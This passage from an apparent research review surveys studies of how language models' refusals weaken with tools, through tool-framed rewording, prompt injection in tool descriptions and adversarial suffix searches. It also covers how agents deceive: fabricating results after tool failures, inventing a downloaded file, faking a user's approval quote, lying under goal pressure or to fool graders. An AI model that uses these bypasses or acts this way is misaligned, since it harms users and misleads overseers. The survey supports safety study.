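| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Agent framing alone had little effect on refusal, and most of the clear effects were increases. Visible tool definitions lowered refusal in all eight models, even though the models were told to answer in prose. Telling them to call a tool lowered it further in every model. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94% in chat to 10%, a drop of 84 points (95% interval 78 to 91). Gemma-4-12B had the smallest drop, from 94% to 78% (95% interval 8 to 23 points).

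In the condition with visible tools, the system prompt told the model to act through tools, but the final instruction told it to write prose. To remove this conflict, Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the condition without the sentence about using tools. Refusal was still 6 to 39 points lower than in chat. For some models, then, much of the drop in refusal occurs when tools that could do harm are visible in the context, even without an instruction to use them.

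In one example, a user asked for help telling clients where to meet for a drug handover. Qwen3-32B refused in chat, but when given tools, it searched for hotels, looked up the clients' addresses and emailed each of them the meeting place.

### What the chat refusals measure

AgentHarm's tasks are written for agents, which complicates the comparison. A chat model told to send emails may refuse because it has no email tool, whether or not the task is harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues also gave the models harmless tasks, and in chat the models refused between 30% and 82% of them, with Gemma-4-12B refusing the most. More than three-quarters of Gemma-4-12B's refusals of harmless tasks mentioned missing tools, whereas nearly all its refusals of harmful tasks mentioned harm, so it did distinguish between the two.

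For the Llama models, it is harder to establish that the refusals lost when they received tools were about safety. In chat, 65% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to harmful tasks were refusals that gave no reason, so some of the refusals that disappeared with tools may not have been about safety. Llama-3.1-8B also had the largest drop in refusals.

The scoring, by contrast, probably makes the drop in refusals look smaller than it is. A judge model scored the two conditions without tools, while a program scored the two with tools by checking for a call to one of the harmful task's tools. The program therefore didn't count a harmful answer in prose as compliance.

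Most of the results held up when the agents could work over several turns until they finished or refused. For seven of the eight models, the refusal rate was within about 7 percentage points of the rate after a single exchange. Llama-3.1-8B was again the exception, refusing 7.5% of the time after one exchange and 31.6% over several turns. It was also the least capable agent, meeting all of a task's requirements in only 6% of the runs in which it called a harmful tool. The fall in its refusal rate to 10% therefore overstates how much harm it would do. The longer runs also used different prompts and tool lists, so this was a rough check.

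A second dataset uses tasks that are not harmful in themselves. In 250 scenarios, a system prompt forbade the model to disclose private information to unauthorised people, and a user asked it to send such information to an unauthorised person. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of these requests in chat and 0.4% with a tool. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 86.4% to zero. The Gemma models' rates fell by only 8 to 11 percentage points, and gpt-oss-20b's change, from 34.0% to 29.6%, could be due to chance. Most models refused less often with a tool on both datasets, but the size of the drop varied greatly from model to model.

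The kind of tool may matter as well. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in five proprietary models that process images as well as text. Tool use raised the rate of failed refusals by 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 points with a more structured prompt. When the researchers gave a model only a tool for zooming in, what the tool returned made no difference to refusal. The effect may have been small because zooming in on a picture does not carry out a harmful request, whereas sending an email can. This explanation is a guess, since the models and requests also differed from those in AgentHarm.

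### Requests refused in chat and carried out with tools

A lower average refusal rate does not show what happened to the particular requests that a model refused in chat. In October 2026, *Behavior Beyond Text* measured this with conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat whose tool version leads to an unsafe call. If $T_R$ is the set of requests that the model refused in chat, then

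$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests in } T_R \text{ with an unsafe call}}{\text{all requests in } T_R}.$$

Qwen3-14B received the same 384 harmful requests in chat and with tools. It refused 75.3% of them in chat, or about 289. With tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of $150/289 \approx 52\%$.

A program used 20 fixed rules to identify unsafe calls. For example, a call broke a rule if the model asked for protected health data or wrote "skip_approval" in a field meant for an approval number. The rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of each model's runs on harmless requests, so false alarms account for little of the result.

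For comparison, the table also shows how often the model made an unsafe call for requests it had *not* refused in chat, calculated from the study's totals.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
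| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made unsafe calls less often for requests it had refused in chat. Llama's rate was roughly half as high for these requests. Qwen's was only slightly lower, so its refusals in chat do little to predict what it will do with tools. Command-R's low figure is weak evidence of safety. The model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, and it used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests.

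Conditioned divergence has a weakness that the null test described earlier would expose. If a model's answers vary between runs, selecting requests that it refused once guarantees some apparent failures later. For example, a model that refuses every request with a probability of 75%, independently each time and whatever the format, would comply with 25% of the selected requests on a second attempt in the same chat. Putting each request to the chat model twice would show how much of the divergence arises this way.

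As in *Mind the GAP*, a safety prompt helped but was not always enough. Compared with a neutral system prompt, it lowered conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama, but the rate in Qwen was still 39%, down from 63%.

### Rewording between modes

The prompts in *Behavior Beyond Text* also differed between modes. The chat versions did not mention tools, while the tool versions asked for particular tools by name. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of this wording.

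The wording of a harmful request can greatly affect how often a model refuses it. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compared 1,040 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair stated a harmful aim directly, while the other expressed it as a series of tool operations that each looked legitimate. With the tool wording, the refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 45.0% in GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% in DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

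A judge model confirmed that nearly all the pairs had the same meaning, but prompts with the same aim can differ in how openly they state it. The models may have refused less partly because they had to infer the aim, as in the earlier tests that scattered it over several passages. The results by type of harm fit this explanation. Models complied with more than half of the requests involving fraud and discrimination, which can be broken into ordinary-looking steps. Refusal rates stayed high for hate speech, where the text itself is harmful however many steps lead up to it.

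Rodríguez and colleagues kept the wording of the task identical and still found a gap in all eight models, so rewording cannot fully explain the gaps. Rewording does make gaps from different studies hard to compare, and it probably adds to the larger ones.

### Harm that a model detects but does not refuse

Some of the written reasoning in *Mind the GAP* suggests that a model with tools can recognize harm and still fail to refuse. Cartagena and Teixeira used a keyword classifier to sort 254 of Claude's runs with forbidden calls, and it labelled 222 of them as cases where the model acknowledged the risk and then acted anyway. Keyword matching is crude, so the exact count means little. Another run gives a clearer example. Claude identified a manipulative role-play prompt in its reasoning and resolved not to go along with it, but then tried to read four production credentials, on the grounds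 that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. Software blocked the attempts.

Internal activations give more systematic evidence. Rodríguez and colleagues recorded each model's activations just before it began its reply. If $\mu_H$ is the average activation for harmful tasks and $\mu_B$ the average for harmless ones, the direction from one to the other is

$$r = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}.$$

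The position of an activation $x$ along this direction, $a = x \cdot r$, serves as a harm score. Its AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful task scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The direction found in chats had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91 when applied to contexts with tools. The activations therefore still contained information about whether a task was harmful after tools were added.

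At the same reading, the models refused less often with tools than in chat. The refusal threshold is the reading at which a model refuses half the time, and it was higher with tools in all eight models. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 1 in chat and 5 with tools. The model would usually refuse a task with a reading of 3 in chat but not with tools, and it would refuse a task with a reading of 8 in both. Among the third of harmful tasks with the lowest readings, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. The gap was smaller among those with the highest readings. The results without chat markers had suggested a similar shift in the threshold.

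The threshold result depends on comparing readings across formats, which is difficult because the chat direction and the tool direction differ in most models. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.22 to 0.71, while two estimates within the same format agreed at 0.94 or higher. Adding tools also moved activations along many directions unrelated to harm. Equal readings may therefore not mean that the model registers equal harm. In chat, models may also have refused some requests because they lacked tools, which could have kept the refusal rate high at low readings. The evidence that harm remains detectable is stronger than the evidence for a specific rise in the threshold.

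Refusals with tools were also easier to break. For each of the seven eligible models, Rodríguez and colleagues chose 8 to 12 tasks that the model refused both in chat and with tools, then ran an automated search for a short string that would undo the refusal. Within 40 steps, the search broke 92% of Qwen3-8B's refusals with tools and 25% of those in chat. For Gemma-4-12B, the figures were 20% and zero. The samples were small, and the two searches were not equally hard because the one with tools aimed for a specific tool call, while the one in chat aimed for an agreeable opening phrase.

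### Restoring the refusal signal

*Behavior Beyond Text* uses the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests, measured in chat, to find what it calls the refusal direction. The name is reasonable because this direction is fairly close to the one that separates refused from answered requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.86. When the models had tools, their position along the refusal direction fell in four of the five models, all except Llama. A lower position also went with unsafe calls in all five, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86, which means that a request that led to an unsafe call had a lower position than one that did not in roughly four out of five comparisons.

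To test whether the lower position causes the unsafe calls, the researchers restored it to its value in chat. If a request has position $a_{\text{chat}}$ in chat and $a_{\text{tool}}$ with tools, the software changes the activation $x$ to

$$x + (a_{\text{chat}} - a_{\text{tool}})\,r.$$

The first column of the table gives the percentage of unsafe cases that became safe after this change. The other two show how.

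| Model | Became safe | Through a safe call | Through no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 6 | 13 |
| Command-R-7B | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13 | 3 | 9 |

In four of the five models, most unsafe calls remained. In all five, the cases that became safe were mainly ones where the model stopped calling tools. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. This makes sense if the direction mainly affects whether a model acts and has little effect on how it fills in a call. Making a model less inclined to act does not also make it leave out the protected data or wait for the approval number.

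Making no tool call is a good outcome when the model should refuse a request, but pushing activations along the refusal direction also stops calls on harmless requests. In Mistral and Llama, a push strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the calls on harmless requests. Weaker pushes gave a better balance between preventing unsafe calls and preserving harmless ones. One reduced the share of harmful requests on which Mistral made unsafe calls from 27% to 17%, without reducing its tool use on harmless requests.

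Removing the direction from the activations also did not reliably reduce refusal in chat. Command-R, Mistral and Llama refused less, as expected, but Gemma and Qwen refused more, with Qwen's refusal rate rising from 78% to 94%. At least in those two models, the direction predicts unsafe calls but is not a simple switch for refusal, so it looks more useful for detecting unsafe calls than for preventing them.

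### The source of an instruction

Tools also bring in text from people other than the user, and that text may contain instructions. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, tested whether models treat the same malicious instruction differently depending on where it appears. In June 2026 they gave ten open-weight models 98 such instructions, for example to read a file containing a private key, and kept the wording of each the same in every position. Five of the models were "agent-native", meaning their developers advertised tool use as a main aim of training, and the other five were general models. The table shows how often the models followed the instructions, in per cent.

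| Position of the instruction | Agent-native models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| User message, no tools available | 24 | 54 |
| User message, tools available | 53 | 78 |
| System message | 50 | 57 |
| Tool description or tool result | 41 | 42 |

Making tools available sharply increased compliance while the instruction stayed in the user's message. Part of the increase may come from scoring, because a judge model scored the replies without tools and tended to miss successes, while a program scored the replies with tools. Still, the increase agrees with what Rodríguez and colleagues found when they made tools visible. The models never made the malicious calls without a malicious instruction, so they were not just using whatever tools they had.

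Moving the instruction from the user's message into a tool's text affects models differently. With tools available in both cases, GPT-OSS 120B followed it 10.5 points more often when it came through a tool, while Gemma 3 27B followed it 48 points less often. Two of the other agent-native models showed no clear difference, and the remaining six models followed it less often.

Comparing how often a model follows instructions from the user and from tool text can reverse the result if the model has tools in only one condition. With tools available, Qwen3 Next 80B followed 84% of the instructions when they were in the user's message and 42% when they came through a tool. In ordinary chat it followed only 16%, so comparing tool text with ordinary chat would wrongly suggest that the model follows tool text more readily than the user. The higher rate for tool text came from the model's ability to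 act through tools.

Models also followed malicious instructions more often when they appeared in tool descriptions than in tool results. Agent-native models followed 53% of those in descriptions and 7% of those in results, while general models followed 46% and 17%. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and results as data. The comparison used 50 cases for descriptions and 24 different cases for results, so it is less closely matched than the rest of the experiment, but nine of the ten models showed the same pattern. Adding a tool written by a stranger may therefore be riskier than letting an agent read a stranger's web page.

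Handling an attacker's instruction in a tool description is a different problem from refusing a harmful user. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the user's task, so refusing the whole task is also a failure. A single score for "tool safety" would mix up the two problems.

### Simulated tools and the choice of models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated tools. In *Mind the GAP*, the tools returned every record requested, with no login or permission check. A real system would stop some forbidden calls, so the results show what models attempt rather than how much damage follows. A real system would also return errors, and an agent may respond to an error by trying another method, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Simulation could therefore bias the results in either direction.

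The experiments on internal activations need a model's weights, so they cover only open-weight models. Several of these models are small, and researchers ran most of them without extended reasoning. The few results for proprietary models vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only about 11 points when requests became tool operations. GPT-5.2, given a neutral prompt, made a forbidden call in 69% of runs on forbidden requests. Both models now have successors, and there is no reason to expect one figure to hold for all current agents.

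These findings are consistent with the small average effects of most scaffolds in Gringras's study, because the tools there could not do any harm. The gap appears when a tool can carry out the harmful request. Its origin is unknown, and Rodríguez and colleagues note that it could come from pretraining, safety training, training in tool use or some combination. Tests of finished models cannot distinguish between these. Only training experiments can show whether refusal training on text alone can carry over to tool calls.

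## Honesty outside short question-and-answer exchanges

Safety fine-tuning is also meant to make models honest, which is different from making them accurate. An answer is accurate if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the model believes and, if the model has taken actions, what it did. A model's belief here means the answer it gives when nothing in the context favours another. For example, a model can be honest while repeating a common error, but it is dishonest if it guesses a figure correctly and claims to have looked it up.

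A model's accuracy on short factual questions can change separately from its honesty about its own reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy rose only from 54% to 55%, and wrong answers fell from 46% to 40%. On questions about a missing image, deceptive responses fell from 87% to 9%. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

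Short factual questions train little of this second kind of honesty, because the model has done nothing that it could misreport. An agent may have to tell the user that a search failed, that a file was missing or that half the work is unfinished. Reinforcement learning can even reward the opposite. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for any result it accepts, $c$ points for an honest admission of failure and nothing for a false report that it catches. If it misses false reports with probability $q$, a model that has failed scores higher on average by lying whenever

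$$q > c.$$

If a model gets no reward for an admission, any chance of fooling the grader gives lying a higher expected reward. OpenAI similarly says that models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts receive a high reward.

### One failed search and four graders

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a museum visit and check the opening time online. The search tool returns an error. The museum does in fact open at 10. Here are three possible replies:

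- **Honest report:** "The search failed, so I couldn't check the opening time. I've left the start of the plan open."
- **Silent omission:** The agent writes a plan that begins "in the morning" and doesn't mention the search.
- **Fabrication:** "I checked the museum's website, and it opens at 10."

The score depends on what the grader checks.

| What the grader checks | Honest report | Silent omission | Fabrication |
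|---|---|---|---|
| The reply gives the correct opening time | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The agent did not decline any of a harmless request | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The reply makes no false claim about the agent's work | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The reply acknowledges the failed search | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A grader that checks only the opening time scores the fabrication higher, because the guess happens to be right. A grader that checks for over-refusal also penalises the honest report. Only a grader that checks whether the response acknowledges the failure rewards the honest report, and it needs the tool's output to know that the tool failed.

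### Agreement as user history accumulates

The best-studied failure of honesty in long interactions is sycophancy, or agreeing with the user against the evidence. Researchers can measure how much a user's history changes a model's answers by asking it the same question with and without that history.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from each of 38 people, averaging 34,416 tokens per person. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts and measured how often the replies found no fault with the user. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the chats revealed about the user, raised this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, adding the chats themselves raised the rate by 25%, but the profile had no significant effect.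 Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.1.

Agreement is sometimes appropriate, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or challenge. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, with different material placed before each message. The table shows the change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with the message alone.

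| Material before the message | Change |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then 32,000 tokens of that user's conversation | +3.53 |
| Profile, then 32,000 tokens of science, mathematics and coding | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| 32,000 tokens of science, mathematics and coding | −1.45 |

Information about the user made the models more sycophantic, while longer conversations alone did not on average. The effect was weaker when a long conversation came between the user's profile and the message. Every model agreed more when given a matching profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

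These results don't show that sycophancy keeps growing turn by turn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested one conversation length and wrote the conversations in advance, so the models never had to stay consistent with their own earlier flattery. Jain and colleagues used real conversation histories, but in most of their comparisons, the replies had been written by a different model from the one being tested.

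Short-chat preference data seems to be only a weak cause. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of short conversations, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The difference shrank to 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement does the most harm. In Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by ordinary users, the difference on such claims was 23.4 points, so its size depends on the source of the preferences.

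To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for it in conversations that resembled real use and included the score in the training reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These figures do not separate long conversations from short ones.

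### Claims that the documents do not support

A simple test of a model's honesty about documents is to ask about a person or company they never mention. The model should say that the documents don't mention it, and any details it gives are invented. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) put such questions to 35 models. At 32,000 tokens, only seven models invented answers less than 10% of the time, and the best, GLM 4.5, did so 1.19% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%. These are best-case figures, because each comes from the settings at which that model invented answers least often.

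The rate of invented answers often rises with context length, but not always. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), GLM-4.6's rate rose from 10.2% to 78.6% as the context grew. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 9.6% at 128,000, then rose to 15.2% at 200,000. In Eliav's experiments with the invented encyclopedia, some Claude models increasingly declined questions that they should have corrected as the source grew longer. A test that records only invented answers would count that change as an improvement.

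It is also unclear how many of these inventions are dishonest, because the rates count mistakes and misleading answers together. A model may confuse two similar names among 200,000 tokens, which is a mistake about the text. It may also detect that the name is absent and answer anyway, which misleads the user.

Evidence from ordinary document work is more limited. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found at least one unsupported claim in 12 of 40 responses: 6 of 15 from ChatGPT, 4 of 10 from Gemini and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM, a Google product that cites passages from the user's sources. The samples are too small to rank the products reliably. Agents that gather their own sources also invent material. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a study of about 1,000 reports by such agents, in which invented content accounted for nearly 20% of the errors. One report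 claimed that an investment fund had an annual return of exactly 30.2% over 20 years, a figure that was not public.

### Tool failures that nobody announces

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built a test in which the model's tool never returns a usable answer. Each question asks for an exact value from an invented company system, such as an account balance, so the model cannot know it from training. The software forces a tool call and returns one of eight kinds of failure. A judge model labels a response dishonest if it presents a value the tool result does not support, or if it declines for a false reason, such as an invented privacy policy.

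Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses to 14.1% of 688 questions when the system prompt instructed it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The rate depended heavily on what that value was.

| Tool result | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout, marked as an error | 0.0% |
| Cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Empty | 8.1% |
| Needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
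| Value garbled | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

Every result below the first row came with a status of "ok", so the model had to detect the failure on its own. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Agents fabricated in up to 38% of cases when a fault returned partial data, but they mostly reported the failure honestly after an outright denial.

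The fabrications in the table include some responses that are not lies in the ordinary sense, because Sethi and colleagues also count cases where a model passes on a garbled value as the answer. A user can tell that something went wrong from a balance of "#Zx!!", but not from an invented sum. The overall rate is therefore a better measure of how often the model fails to report a problem than of how often it successfully deceives anyone.

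Adding a prompt instruction to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering reduced the model's dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. Asking the model to verify the result without giving it a way to declare failure reduced the rate only to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues infer that the model behaved dishonestly mainly because it had no approved alternative to answering. They examined prompts from nine agent frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

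However, the test contains only failed tool results, so it cannot show how often the new line would make a model report failure when the tool had worked. That error is the counterpart of over-refusal, and a fair test would measure it too.

False reports can also extend beyond the final message. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents on 200 tasks with problems such as broken tools and incomplete inputs. It describes an agent that could not download a file, invented the contents, saved them under the expected name and told the user that the download had succeeded. A grader that checked only whether the file existed would have passed the agent.

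### Training on tasks that cannot be done

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. It used three settings where earlier models had been especially deceptive:

- Coding tasks had an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as a lack of network access.
- Tools that a question required were switched off or returned error codes.
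- Requests lacked something essential, such as the image they asked about.

The table shows the models' rates of dishonest responses or episodes before and after this training, along with rates from a later comparison from Anthropic.

| Task | Earlier model | Later model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks chosen to prompt deception | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | 61% | 11% |
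| Questions about a missing image | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | 87% | 9% |
| Conversations representing real use | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Reports on the model's own work during training | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.59% | 0.18% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training, so they show that the model learned these tasks but are weak evidence of how it handles new ones. The models also differ in other ways, so the honesty training may not account for the whole improvement. The conversations representing real use are better evidence of transfer. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning flagged deception less than half as often in the newer model. On a separate internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of deceptive cases. A smaller share of its flags may be correct in ordinary traffic, where deception is rarer.

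The 61% for o3 is hard to reconcile with the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was always honest about openly reported errors. One possible reason is that a model can sometimes answer a web question from memory, but not a question about an invented company's account balance. The models and graders also differed. Whatever the cause, an explicit error message does not make every model honest.

Later models have improved further on tests of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, and failed to mention an unavailable search tool ten times as often. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, keeping the earlier context and having each model write a new final turn. A monitor raised lower-severity flags, for faults such as overstated success, on 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for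 Sol. Flags for deception and hidden uncertainty were among those that fell. These replays are closer to deployment than a test with one broken tool. But Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test more often than Sol did, in 9.6% of replays compared with 2.8%, which could make its behaviour look better than it would be in real use.

The figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, come from a classifier that detects final reports contradicting what the model did. It flags only clear-cut cases, so it probably misses many subtler ones. Rates from other tests can be far higher. Anthropic's classifier flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.46% of training episodes, but Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites an earlier Anthropic system card that found dishonest summaries of code in 65.2% of that model's runs on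 a dedicated test. The rate for Claude Fable 5 on the same test was 4.6%. None of these percentages is an estimate of how often users receive a false report.

### Transfer compared with refusal

A model can improve on one test of honesty and get worse on another. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 invented inputs and falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier models. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When the harm seemed low, it more often followed system prompt instructions to assert something it knew to be false. A developer who measured only false claims of completion would have missed this decline.

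GPT-5 shows a similar split. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, by Apollo Research, describes a test in which the system prompt gave the model a goal that it could advance by reporting a false value. GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs, and in 21% when the prompt strongly emphasised the goal. The figures for o3 were 0% and 1%, although o3 was more deceptive on average across Apollo's tests. GPT-5 had learned to admit when a tool is broken, but this evidently did not make it honest whenever lying would advance a goal. OpenAI has also had to expand its own tests, adding two deceptive behaviours for GPT-5.4 Thinking that it had found in an earlier model, one of which was using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources.

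None of these studies measures refusal and honesty in the same model across the same pair of formats, so they cannot settle which transfers better. There is a practical reason to expect honesty to lag, which is that its training data costs more. Whether to refuse a harmful request can usually be judged from the request $q$. Whether a report $y$ is honest depends on the record $h$ of what happened:

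$$\text{refusal label} = g(q), \qquad \text{honesty label} = g'(h, y).$$

An agent's report that "All tests pass" can be true in one run and false in the next, even when the request is the same. A developer who puts 1,000 harmful requests into ten formats needs only about 1,000 decisions on whether to refuse, because the decision for a request generally applies in every format. But ten runs of each of 1,000 agent tasks produce 10,000 reports, and a person or program has to check each report against the record of its own run.

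*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes how to do this checking. The reviewer collects every claim the agent made to the user, including those in documentation and descriptions of code changes, then compares them with the trace, the log of what the agent did. The reviewer looks for work the agent falsely claimed to have completed, errors it left out of a summary, and certainty about things it never verified. The last two are easy to miss because each sentence in the agent's report may look plausible.

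Even a complete trace is not always enough to judge whether a model was honest. Sethi and colleagues set aside 336 questions that asked for something the tool was not designed to provide. A model that declined these because of the tool's limits was being honest, but a judge without the tool's definition could mistake its explanation for a false excuse. A human annotator checked ten cases where this had happened and rejected the judge's label in all of them.

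Developers can avoid much of this work by arranging the failure in advance. If they switch off a tool, any claim to have used it successfully is false, and the grader doesn't have to reconstruct the run. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) do the same for testing in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. In each of their 100 tasks, they fix the failed result and the available evidence before the model writes its report. Such tasks are easy to grade but cover only the failures that somebody thought to build. OpenAI mentions disabled tools and tools that returned error codes when describing its broken tools, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash failed when the tool reported success but returned something unusable.

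Long runs are even harder to cover. Anthropic lists very long trajectories among the blind spots of its audit. While monitoring internal use, it also found a kind of false report that switching off a tool would not reveal. When software required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, Claude Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation of approval that the user had never written.

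## Putting long and tool-using examples into safety training

Researchers can check whether safety data needs to resemble deployment by training copies of one model on safety data in different formats, then testing each copy in the format used in deployment. If short chats work as well as examples that resemble deployment, the data doesn't need to resemble it. Experiments so far have studied length and tool use separately, mostly in open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters.

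### One dataset with and without its long contexts

Huang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with LongSafety, their training set of about 17,000 long-context examples. Each example pairs a long context and a question with a safe response. In one task, a loaded political question follows an encyclopedia article on the topic. In another, a harmful statement is buried in unrelated text. The set also includes contexts full of harmful dialogues, like those in the many-example training described earlier.

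To isolate the effect of length, the researchers made a control version with the same questions and responses but without the long contexts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each version, and also on the short safety datasets HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. Half of every training mix was general long-context instruction data. The test had about 1,000 questions with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, and the table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the safe response.

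| Safety data in the training mix | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| LongSafety, short control | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| LongSafety, full version | 54.5 | 63.7 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data and general long-context training cannot together make a model safe in long contexts. Their own control qualifies this. If $s_0$ is the score before training, the share of the gain that the short control achieved is

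$$\frac{s_{\text{short}} - s_0}{s_{\text{long}} - s_0},$$

which is 64% for Llama and 62% for Qwen. The short control also beat HH-RLHF by more than the full version beat the short control. For these models, choosing the right questions and responses mattered more than surrounding them with long text.

The long contexts probably helped, but the evidence is weak. Without pairing, the 95% interval for the gap between the full version and the short control is about −0.3 to 8.5 points for Llama and 0.4 to 8.9 for Qwen. Pairing would probably narrow these intervals, but they don't account for variation between training runs.

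The control is also imperfect. Its training still included long examples in the general data, so the result doesn't show that short data would be enough by itself. On the other hand, some questions make no sense without the context, such as those in a task that asks which crimes a character in the text committed. A control that kept the harmful passage and removed only the padding might have narrowed the gap further.

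The scoring also casts doubt on the results, because the models learned to write safe responses but were tested on choosing one, usually from four options. *Fake Alignment* showed that these abilities can differ widely. The safe option was often a refusal, so a model could score higher just by becoming more inclined to refuse. In a separate run on LongSafety without the general data, all six models tested gained more on tasks missing from the training set than on tasks included in it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gained 12.0 points on the missing tasks and 0.5 on the others. This could be real generalization, but a broad shift towards refusal would produce the same pattern.

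Scores on ordinary long-context tasks did not fall on average, which suggests that the training did not cause widespread refusal. However, the evaluation does not include harmless long-context requests that look harmful. In one example that the paper presents as an improvement, the trained model refuses to answer a self-described cybersecurity analyst's question about common hacking techniques. Before the training, the model had answered with little more than the names of well-known attacks and tools.

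Two further results make it seem less important to match the length of training examples to the length of prompts in deployment. The training examples were at most 32,000 tokens long, yet Qwen's score rose by 15 points at both 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Llama's rose by only 3.4 and 1.4 points. The long examples also helped with short prompts that disguise a harmful request. On a test of such prompts, Llama's safety score was 5.9 before training, 13.8 with the short control and 33.7 with the full version, and Qwen's results were similar. Perhaps the long examples teach a model to find a harmful aim among other material, a skill it also needs for disguised requests.

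Long examples without safety content may not make a model safer. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), researchers added 1,970 mostly harmless questions with documents of up to 1,000 words each to the training mix for Qwen2.5 7B. The model became slightly more helpful, but its harm score after training was 0.05, compared with 0.03 without them. Both scores are very low, so the difference matters little in practice.

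### Carrying short-context preferences into long contexts

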